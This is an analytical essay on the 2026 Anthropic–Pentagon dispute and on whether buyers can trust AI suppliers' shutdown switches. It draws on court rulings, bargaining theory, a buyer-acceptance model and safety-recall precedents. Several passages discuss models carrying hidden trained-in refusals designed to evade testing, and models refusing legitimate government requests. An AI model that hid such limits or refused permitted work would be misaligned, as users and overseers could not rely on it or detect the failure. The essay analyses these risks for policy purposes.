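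### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. But they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon worked under these limits for two years. In that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

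In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract, which extended the demand to Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.

Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The weapons argument is about a product that might fail, but the surveillance argument is partly about what a government should do with a product that works, which a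 buyer could reasonably call politics rather than safety.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

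President Trump announced the penalty at 3.47 pm on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that this order had no legal basis.

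### Two laws against sabotage

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let him exclude a supplier from military contracts. The older law, from 2010, covers systems used for national security and defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses similar wording but also covers extracting data and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product.

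Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that Congress had Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky in mind when it wrote the 2018 law. Anthropic knew of no earlier use of this exclusion power. Hegseth was therefore treating an American company with a Top Secret clearance much as Britain had treated Huawei.

Challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in federal district court in San Francisco, before Judge Rita Lin, and the one under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

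### The "operational veto"

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. His argument has five steps:

1. The military must be free to use its tools for any lawful purpose.
2. Anthropic insisted on limits that go beyond the law, and so put its own judgement above the military's.
3. A company that thinks this way might disable its model, or change how it behaves, in the middle of an operation that crosses one of its red lines.
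4. AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so the Pentagon could not be sure of noticing in time.
5. Anthropic is therefore seeking an "operational veto", which makes it a supply-chain risk.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Michael had little evidence for it. He complained that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said he meant a meeting in December 2025, at which the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an attack would see it as asking a company for permission. Michael's complaint was fair with respect to the contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing a refusal.

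Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the question with another supplier and, as far as Lin could tell, did nothing further. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The rest of Michael's case was about trust. He wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while the two sides were still negotiating.

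A more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, used it to object to Lin's judgment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates uncertainty merely by keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on. An officer planning an operation has to know whether the tool will work, and even a supplier with honest motives can leave that in doubt.

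### Anthropic's reply

In response to the third step, Anthropic denied that it had any way to reach a deployed copy of Claude. The Pentagon's version did include a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. Michael had also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. A deployed copy could not drift in this way because it doesn't learn or change.

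The company also denied having a motive for sabotage. Its lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms without complaint and then undermined them in secret. This is a good argument against a plot but a weaker one against Thayer's version, because a company that sincerely objects to a use might say so openly and also train its model to refuse it.

By the summer, the government's lawyers no longer maintained that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. They argued instead that it could secretly alter a model "in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. Kelly Dunbar, who represented Anthropic in Washington, had described this change at a hearing in May. According to Courthouse News, Dunbar said that without the theory that Anthropic could "pull the plug" on a strike, the government had only a fear of undetectable limits in future models.

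The Pentagon's tests of new versions reduce that fear but can't remove it. Suppose a hidden flaw makes a model refuse one in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who tries 1,000 such requests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance. The Pentagon's testers did better than random sampling because they used prompts that resembled real missions. But if someone had designed the refusal to appear only in circumstances nobody thought to test, even 30,000 tries might miss it.

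Lin noted that the Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. It could protect itself by keeping the old one, but it would then fall behind as rivals' models improved, much as it would under support denial.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon could still use its ordinary contracting powers to stop using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

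On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. After the two decisions, Anthropic could not get new Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and decided almost everything in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before Michael's memorandum, which he wrote three days after Hegseth announced the designation. She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond first, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about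 remote access. On the 2010 law, she held that Congress was worried about covert attacks, not about a supplier that argues openly over its contract. Many suppliers could hide something in an update, and Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. It also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term he considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI.

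The majority took the risk of built-in limits seriously. It observed that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

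Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside companies to fix the problem. Lin gave the episode little weight because the agency had not been using the version made for government and nobody suspected malice. But even a refusal without malice can stop a task, and a soldier may not have time to wait for a fix.

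The judges disagreed about how much the government has to prove when nobody can fully inspect the product. Lin was willing to defer to the Pentagon on security but wanted a concrete reason to suspect this particular company. The majority thought that weighing uncertain risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao had already suggested in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough.

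That standard would cover many suppliers, because every large AI model is somewhat unpredictable and an official's distrust is hard to disprove. Henderson disagreed with the majority over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

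On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. Morse based this on the court's reversal of rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would let Anthropic compete for military work again but would not bring back the business it has lost, since the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October.

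### A fear without a foreign supplier

In the older disputes, the governments that feared leverage were buying from abroad, or from a company that a foreign government could command. The Pentagon was buying from Anthropic, an American company subject to American law, which no foreign government could have ordered to disable Claude. Michael was worried about the company itself, because it had opinions about war and surveillance and was prepared to lose a contract over them.

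This kind of resistance therefore doesn't require a foreign supplier. Lockheed Martin doesn't tell air forces which lawful missions they may fly, so F-35 buyers worry about the US government and hardly at all about Lockheed. When an AI developer sets its own rules on use, foreign customers have to worry about the developer as well as its government.

The Pentagon also had a power that most buyers lack. Hegseth could declare Anthropic a danger to American security, which Switzerland, for example, can't do to Lockheed Martin. The effects of the designation went well beyond military work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and the company estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon was threatening to cut off Anthropic, and Anthropic never threatened to withdraw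 Claude.

### Limits that a developer trains into a model

The Pentagon kept objecting after Anthropic denied having a kill switch, as the history of Huawei and the F-35 would suggest. The denial did have some effect, because the government stopped defending the claim about remote shutdown once Anthropic had given sworn evidence against it. But the government then found another reason for concern, which was enough for two of the three judges in Washington.

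A supplier of jets mostly affects a delivered aircraft through parts and data. An AI developer shapes its product's behavior more directly, before delivery, because training determines which requests the model will carry out and which it will refuse. A trained refusal differs from an ordinary kill switch because nobody presses anything and the developer may not know it happened. But it can look much the same to the user, because the product stops working at a moment that someone else's decisions helped determine.

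Proof that a developer can't reach a model therefore addresses only part of a buyer's worry. The buyer would also need to know what training had put into the model, and at present neither the developer nor the buyer can fully establish that. Trained limits benefit the buyer too. A model without any might follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or give confident advice on a task it can't do. The Pentagon presumably wants a model to refuse some requests, and its dispute is over who decides which ones.

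### Reassurance by giving up the switch

Anthropic's best argument was that it could not shut Claude down, but this also meant admitting that it could not carry out a safety shutdown on these networks. Any channel that let Anthropic stop a dangerous model would also have let it stop a military operation. If the company had kept such a channel, Michael would have been right that it had the means to stop an operation, and could have been wrong only about its motive.

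Anthropic didn't give up this power to win the lawsuit. It follows from the way classified networks work, and Anthropic had accepted it when it agreed to supply them. The cost depends on what goes wrong:

- *The model malfunctions.* The Pentagon can turn it off and has every reason to do so. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it would learn of the fault only if the Pentagon reported it or if other customers met the same problem. It could then warn the Pentagon and offer a new version.
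- *The Pentagon breaks one of the two limits.* Anthropic can't stop this and probably wouldn't find out. It could sue for breach of contract if it did. Zittrain's buyer-held switch for tanks had the same gap.

Giving the buyer the switch therefore keeps most of the protection against accidents but almost none of the protection against the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent. The contract was the only remaining safeguard against those uses, which helps explain why Anthropic would not give up two clauses it could not itself enforce.

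A developer that gives up its ability to shut a model down may still lose a customer who distrusts how the model was trained. Lin accepted that Anthropic had no control over deployed models, which was central to her finding that the designation was based on a mistake. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion anyway.

### How far was this about a cut-off?

The comparison with product kill switches is weaker if the Pentagon never seriously feared a shutdown. Lin thought it did not, and cited several facts that were hard to reconcile with such a fear. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The Pentagon kept using the model for months after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

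Some of this evidence is less damaging than Lin suggests. A buyer can need a product and still distrust its supplier, as several European air forces do with the F-35, and needing the product makes the distrust more serious. The six months of continued use may show only that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

Michael's email is harder to explain. A signed contract would not have changed Anthropic's ability to hide limits in a future model. The Pentagon could answer that a company that had accepted all lawful uses would have less reason to hide limits. But its lawyers told Lin that the risk existed whatever the contract said. If so, Michael had no reason to be pleased that an agreement was near.

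Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. He offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted one phrase, and he didn't ask for more testing, access to the training process or a promise never to disable the model. Someone who mainly feared sabotage would have asked for at least one of these. The Pentagon probably objected mainly to a supplier deciding what the military may do with a product it buys. Officials seem to have added the fear that Anthropic might disable the model when they needed to satisfy laws about sabotage.

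This makes the Pentagon more like John Deere's American customers, who wanted to control their own tractors, than like the governments that worried about the F-35. The dispute is strong evidence that a powerful buyer will resist a developer's limits on use, even limits it has worked under for two years. It is weaker evidence that buyers fear a safety shutdown, because Anthropic couldn't carry one out and hadn't asked for the power to do so.

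## Can a buyer tell a safety shutdown from leverage?

A supplier that wanted to coerce a buyer would probably claim to have cut off the service for safety reasons. That claim is easy to make, and an honest developer that had found a real danger would say the same thing, so the buyer learns little from it. Before signing a contract, the buyer can ask what would stop the supplier from misusing the switch. After a shutdown, it can look at how the supplier or the government carried it out for clues to the motive.

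### What makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling explains in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that people can gain by giving up an option, because others no longer have to guess whether they will use it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will stand and fight. Schelling saw this kind of commitment at work during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters.

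The same applies to a supplier's promise not to use a switch. Anthropic cannot access Claude on closed military networks, which assures the buyer more than a contract could but also prevents the company from shutting Claude down for safety. Most developers would like to give up using the switch as leverage but keep it for safety. They need a commitment that binds them while the model is safe and releases them when it becomes dangerous, and this works only if someone else can tell whether the model is dangerous.

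The kings of England had a similar problem with their creditors. A king had the power to enforce other people's debts and to ignore his own. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then stopped paying interest, cut the rate to 8 per cent, and did not repay the principal until 1628.

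*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make his promises to lenders believable. He can build a record of keeping his word, or he can accept rules that prevent him from breaking it. According to the paper, a good record alone has very rarely been enough. A king who expects to borrow again next year has a reason to repay this year's loan, but that reason is much weaker if he may lose a war and his throne with it. A supplier's record of restraint is likewise least reliable in a crisis, when the buyer may need the product most.

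Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also began setting aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6 to 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. On this account, William could borrow far more than James I because he had less power to default.

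Lenders may have taken longer to convince than these figures suggest. Sussman and Yafeh's later paper, which borrows the title *Constitutions and Commitment* to dispute the argument, found that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after 1688. Interest rates also rose and fell with wars and political instability for much of the following century. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, even well-designed rules can take decades to earn trust, which is longer than a company choosing an AI model this year can wait.

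The English solution also relied on political representation, which foreign buyers of AI lack. As North and Weingast explain, wealthy lenders had representatives in Parliament who could block a default. A French hospital has no representative in the US Congress. American courts and legislators may restrain an official who wants to cut it off, but they would do so mainly to protect American interests, which won't always match the hospital's.

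### Why a better switch is harder to trust

A safety switch has to work quickly and be hard to evade, but both qualities also make it more useful for coercion. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a similar conflict in threats between states. It starts from Schelling's observation that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. Someone who expects to be shot whether or not he stops has no reason to stop. Greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily come back with another demand.

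The three political scientists tested this on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each person read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept or broken an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. Making China stronger raised belief in its threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, belief in its assurance was about a third of a point higher, belief in its threat was almost the same, and people were about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

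These results suggest that a powerful actor can earn trust through restraint without becoming weaker, so a developer could keep an effective switch and still reassure customers by using it sparingly. But the results come from one survey of ordinary citizens reacting to a story, and governments buying critical technology may be harder to reassure. People were also less willing overall to resist a stronger China, even though they trusted it less. A buyer may likewise accept a supplier's switch because it needs the product, as many F-35 buyers did, while still expecting the supplier to misuse it.

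In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this conflict between threats and assurances the assurance dilemma. He uses it to explain why powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion. By one count, the stronger side got what it demanded only 36 per cent of the time. Pauly earlier applied the idea to nuclear negotiations with Iran in an article described in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024).

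One of Pauly's explanations is that states often use the same punishment to back several demands, so a target can meet one demand and still be punished over another. In August 2023, the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Before Iran had received any of it, the Iranian-backed group Hamas attacked Israel. In response, Washington persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again, even though Iran had released the detainees as agreed.

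The purpose of an AI shutdown could change in the same way. Suppose a government takes a model offline because of a real jailbreak, and while engineers are repairing it, a trade dispute breaks out with a country that depends on the model. Officials could delay restoring service there until they get a concession. The shutdown would then be leverage, even though nobody had lied about the original danger. A buyer therefore needs to know what will end a shutdown as well as what may start one.

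### When should a buyer accept the switch?

A buyer can reasonably accept a switch without fully trusting whoever holds it. Suppose the buyer is choosing between an AI system that the supplier can shut down and the best alternative that it can't. The decision depends on five quantities, with all gains and losses in the same units, such as millions of dollars:

- *A* is how much more the switchable system is worth to the buyer each year than the alternative.
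- *s* is the yearly chance of a real hazard that leads the supplier to shut the system down.
- *B* is the loss to the buyer that this shutdown would prevent.
- *l* is the yearly chance of a coercive or mistaken shutdown.
- *D* is what the buyer loses when the service stops.

A justified shutdown prevents a loss of *B* but costs the buyer *D*, so on average it is worth *s*(*B* − *D*) a year. Coercive and mistaken shutdowns prevent nothing and cost *lD* a year. A buyer who cares only about average gains and losses should accept the switch if:

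*A* + *s*(*B* − *D*) > *lD*

For example, if *s* is 0.05, *B* is 30 and *l* is 0.1, the buyer's decision depends on the system's advantage and the cost of losing it.

| Situation | A | D | A + s(B − D) | lD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage | 5 | 20 | 5.5 | 2 | Accept |
| Small advantage | 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 2 | Refuse |
| Small advantage, with a fallback model | 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | Accept |

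In the first case, the protection a justified shutdown provides is worth only 0.5 a year, a tenth of the system's advantage over the alternative. The buyer accepts the switch because of that advantage, and would do so even if the protection were worth nothing.

Where the advantage is small, more trust would help. With *D* at 20, the buyer would accept the switch if it estimated the yearly chance of a coercive or mistaken shutdown at below 7.5 per cent instead of 10. A fallback model that cuts *D* to 5 would help much more, because the buyer could then accept a chance of up to 45 per cent. The buyer can also test a fallback in advance by switching to it for a day, but can only guess at a supplier's future motives.

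The model leaves out harm to other people, because *B* counts only the buyer's own losses. In the second case, if each justified shutdown also spared outsiders a loss of more than 10, the buyer and outsiders together would be better off with the switch, but the buyer would still refuse it. The buyer's interest differs most from the combined interest when customers lose a working model because of someone else's misuse. Their *B* is zero, so even a justified shutdown only hurts them. Buyers may therefore reject switches that society should want, even if the supplier is honest.

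*B* should also exclude any harm the buyer could have prevented alone. A hospital that monitors its AI tools and can turn them off itself gains less from the supplier's switch than a small firm that would never notice a fault.

Other simplifications make the switch look safer than it is. The model uses the same loss whenever the service stops, but a coercive supplier would stop it when the loss is greatest. A supplier may also get what it wants with a threat alone. A buyer that would lose 20 in a shutdown might make a concession worth 15 to avoid one, and a count of shutdowns would miss this. Relying more heavily on the system also makes a buyer a more tempting target, so *l* may rise with *D*. A fallback is then worth even more than the table suggests, because a supplier has little to gain by threatening a buyer that can manage without the system.

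### Clues after a shutdown

After a shutdown, a customer can use clues to update its estimate of the motive. Suppose it initially considers safety and leverage equally likely, then learns that the shutdown affected every customer. If that is true of 90 per cent of safety shutdowns and 20 per cent of those used as leverage, the odds in favour of safety rise from even to 4.5 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.2), a probability of about 82 per cent.

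The customer next learns that whoever ordered the shutdown left comparable rival models alone. If this happens in 30 per cent of safety shutdowns and 80 per cent of coercive ones, the odds that the shutdown was for safety fall from 4.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8), or a probability of about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once the motive is known. Both clues were present in the June 2026 shutdown, but the numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate Washington's motives.

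People who start with different expectations can see the same evidence and still disagree. Someone who initially put the chance that the shutdown was for safety at 80 per cent would raise it to about 87 per cent, while someone who started at 20 per cent would raise it to only about 30. A European politician who already distrusted Washington and an American official who trusted it could therefore both reason correctly about the same shutdown and reach opposite conclusions.

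A strategic supplier can also imitate the signs of a safety shutdown. If coercers learned that customers trust broad cut-offs, they might make 80 per cent of their cut-offs broad instead of 20 per cent. A broad cut-off would then raise the probability that the motive was safety from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. Breadth is better evidence of a developer's motives than of a government's, because a broad cut-off harms a developer far more than it harms a government.

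The supplier's demands are harder to disguise, because a target can't comply unless it knows what the coercer wants. If service returns once engineers have repaired a fault, without anyone having to make concessions, the shutdown was probably for safety. But a government could make its demand in private, without other customers hearing of it. It could also cut off a service once, without asking for anything, to make its later threats more believable.

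Not every shutdown is simply a safety measure or leverage, since officials can also make honest mistakes or have mixed motives. A customer might correctly conclude that nobody meant to coerce it and still expect more shutdowns, because a careless official can do as much damage as a hostile one. The acceptance model therefore includes mistakes in *l*.

### The developer's promise and the government's

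Most foreign buyers of a hosted American model depend on two promises, one from the developer not to misuse its controls and one from the US government not to make the developer misuse them. A buyer can negotiate the developer's promise in a contract, but the developer has no authority to make the government's.

The government's power comes partly from decisions that companies made for business reasons. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that companies build central hubs because hubs are efficient, and that states with legal power over a hub can then watch what passes through it or cut others off. They call a hub used to cut others off a chokepoint. In the 1970s, European and American banks worried about depending on a payment messaging system owned by one New York bank, so they set up SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. By 2016 it connected some 11,000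 financial institutions. The banks had avoided depending on a single competitor, but they had also built a chokepoint, because the United States and its allies could together make SWIFT cut off other countries.

A government with legal power over a hub also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the order. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the US could use its position to gather information from internet communications but lacked the institutions to cut other states off from them. The June 2026 order showed that export control could cut foreigners off from AI models.

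AI may be a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT. Farrell and Newman note that their theory applies less well to goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Several developers sell capable models, and a bank can switch developers without persuading every other bank to switch too. But that helps a foreign buyer only if the order doesn't also apply to other good developers.

A developer can't guarantee the government's promise by strengthening its own. It could offer to pay heavy damages for every wrongful shutdown, but the official who ordered the shutdown wouldn't have to pay them. It could promise to fight improper orders in court, but its customers might lose the model during the case. And if it promised to disobey a lawful order, few customers would believe it.

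Pauly describes a case from 1757 in which a sincere promise failed for a similar reason. The French general Montcalm agreed terms for the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in present-day New York. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, and did not accept terms that denied it to them. They attacked the British as they left, killing or wounding dozens. Pauly thinks Montcalm lost control of his allies rather than deceiving the British. A developer has even less control over its government than Montcalm had over his allies, because the developer has to obey the government.

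In the acceptance model, suppose the yearly chance of a coercive or mistaken shutdown is 2 per cent from the developer acting alone and 8 per cent from a government order. If the two are independent, the combined chance is about 10 per cent, as in the table. The buyer with a small advantage and no fallback would accept the switch only if this chance were below 7.5 per cent. A perfect commitment from the developer would still leave the 8 per cent from government orders, so the buyer would refuse. If the government made a perfect commitment instead, only 2 per cent would remain, and the buyer would accept even if the developer promised nothing.

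The government's promise is also harder to make, because a government can change the rules that bind it, much as the Stuart kings could change the terms of their loans. One branch of the American government might also give a foreign buyer an assurance that another branch can undo. Pauly points out that in 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia.

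Even a sincere assurance may not survive political change. In 2003, the US and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi, the ruler of Libya, to give up his nuclear programme, partly by assuring him that they would not attack him if he did. Eight years later, their air forces helped to overthrow him. They had reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, but a buyer planning to rely on one country's AI for a decade would have to allow for such changes.

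The American Academy in Berlin (2026) advertised a talk on these problems for 11 June, the day before Washington ordered Anthropic's models offline. The Academy noted in its announcement that US foreign policy had increasingly embraced unpredictability. Unpredictability may help a government frighten its opponents into concessions, but it also makes the government's promises of restraint harder to believe.

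A domestic buyer such as the Pentagon mainly needs a promise from the developer, while a European hospital also needs one from the US government. The hospital can bargain with the developer but has almost no influence over that government.

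## What rules could keep a shutdown right for safety only?

Governments already stop products for safety, and buyers mostly accept it. Carmakers recall cars, food agencies pull contaminated batches from shops, and in March 2019 aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines didn't have to trust the authorities' motives, because laws and procedures limited how they could use a grounding. Legislators could borrow many of these limits for AI, though each would prevent only some ways of using a shutdown as leverage, and several would delay a shutdown.

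### Recalls and groundings

Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European authorities followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents had a similar cause.

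When the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, airlines lost the use of nearly 400 aircraft, most for at least 20 months, but they had several reasons to accept this. US law lets the FAA ground an aircraft immediately only in an emergency that concerns air safety. The order applied to American airlines as well as foreign ones. Investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia, who did not answer to the FAA, published reports pointing to flight-control software that had pushed the nose down. In August 2020 the FAA published the repairs it proposed to require, so everyone could see what would end the grounding, and that November it cleared the aircraft to fly.

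The FAA issued the order on little more than a strong suspicion, and most of the proof came later. The first Ethiopian report appeared three weeks after the order. Airlines could accept this because they knew that people outside the FAA would check the suspicion and publish what they found.

Some people still suspected the regulators' motives. China had grounded the MAX first, during a trade dispute with Washington, and critics of the FAA thought the agency had waited in order to protect Boeing. Suspicion of China mostly faded when regulators with very different interests also grounded the aircraft. It returned because Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, about two years after American airlines. China had good reason to ground the aircraft, but outsiders found it harder to explain why the grounding lasted so long.

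Toyota had a similar problem in early 2010, when American officials pressed it over cars that sped up on their own. The US government owned about 60 per cent of General Motors at the time, so it was investigating its own company's competitor. It asked NASA engineers to look for a fault in Toyota's electronics, and in 2011 they reported finding none, though the sticking pedals and loose floor mats for which Toyota had recalled millions of cars were real.

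Russia's 2006 ban on Georgian wine looks much more like political leverage than a safety measure. Russia said the wine was contaminated, but it imposed the ban during a political quarrel and applied it to every Georgian producer. It lifted the ban in 2013, after a new Georgian government had improved relations.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic had few of the features that made the 737 MAX grounding acceptable. Lutnick relied on an export law, the government did not publish its evidence, the order treated people differently by nationality, and Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would end it.

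### Who loses service, and who decides

One possible rule is that a shutdown must reach all customers or none, including those in the country that ordered it. A government could then no longer cut off an ally while sparing its own hospitals. The rule wouldn't delay a shutdown, because the developer wouldn't have to sort its users first. But it would have to cover the return to service too, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first after everyone lost it at the same time in June. The rule also wouldn't stop a government willing to inconvenience its own citizens, which is easier when they have good substitutes.

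Applied strictly, the rule would stop a developer from closing one account that is running an extortion campaign while leaving everyone else's open. Developers should be able to do that, so the rule needs an exception for misuse. Anyone who wanted to use a shutdown for coercion would try to invoke that exception. Legislators could narrow it by requiring the developer to name the conduct it objects to, and by ruling out nationality and ownership as grounds. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies would then not qualify, though Anthropic would reply that the ownership itself creates the danger.

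Another rule would allow a shutdown only after an independent assessor had certified the danger. This would make it much harder for officials to invent a danger as a pretext, but they could still choose which real dangers to act on. An assessor might truthfully certify a jailbreak in one company's model while the government ignored the same weakness in a rival's, so the assessor would need to test comparable models as well. The assessor might repeat a known jailbreak within hours but need weeks to work out how much it helps an attacker, which might be too long to wait. Officials could instead order the shutdown first and obtain the certificate soon afterwards, as with the 737 MAX.

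A developer could also set the trigger for a shutdown in advance. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. For now, its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is real. Nobody can bargain over an automatic shutdown once it has started, but whoever sets the threshold can still misuse it.

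A third possibility is to require two parties to approve a shutdown. Suppose each would approve 90 per cent of necessary shutdowns and 10 per cent of unnecessary ones. If they judge independently, both will approve only 1 per cent of the unnecessary shutdowns, but also only 81 per cent of the necessary ones. Each shutdown would also have to wait for the slower party. Slashdot described a similar idea for AI training, in which several parties would have to approve a risky task.

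Requiring two parties to agree to a shutdown offers protection only if the parties are independent, and a developer is not independent of its government. Lutnick's threat of prosecution left Anthropic little choice. An allied government would be a better second party for foreign buyers, but it could keep a dangerous model running by refusing to agree, or ask for something in return for its consent. A compromise would let either party stop a model for a day but require both to agree to a longer shutdown.

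### Could the embedded assessors certify a danger?

Some outside assessors already work inside the leading companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

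In June, a small team of these assessors with access to Fable 5 and the Amazon report could have repeated the jailbreak, tried the same prompts on Anthropic's older models, and told officials the result before the weekend was over. Customers would have had an answer from someone other than Anthropic or the government.

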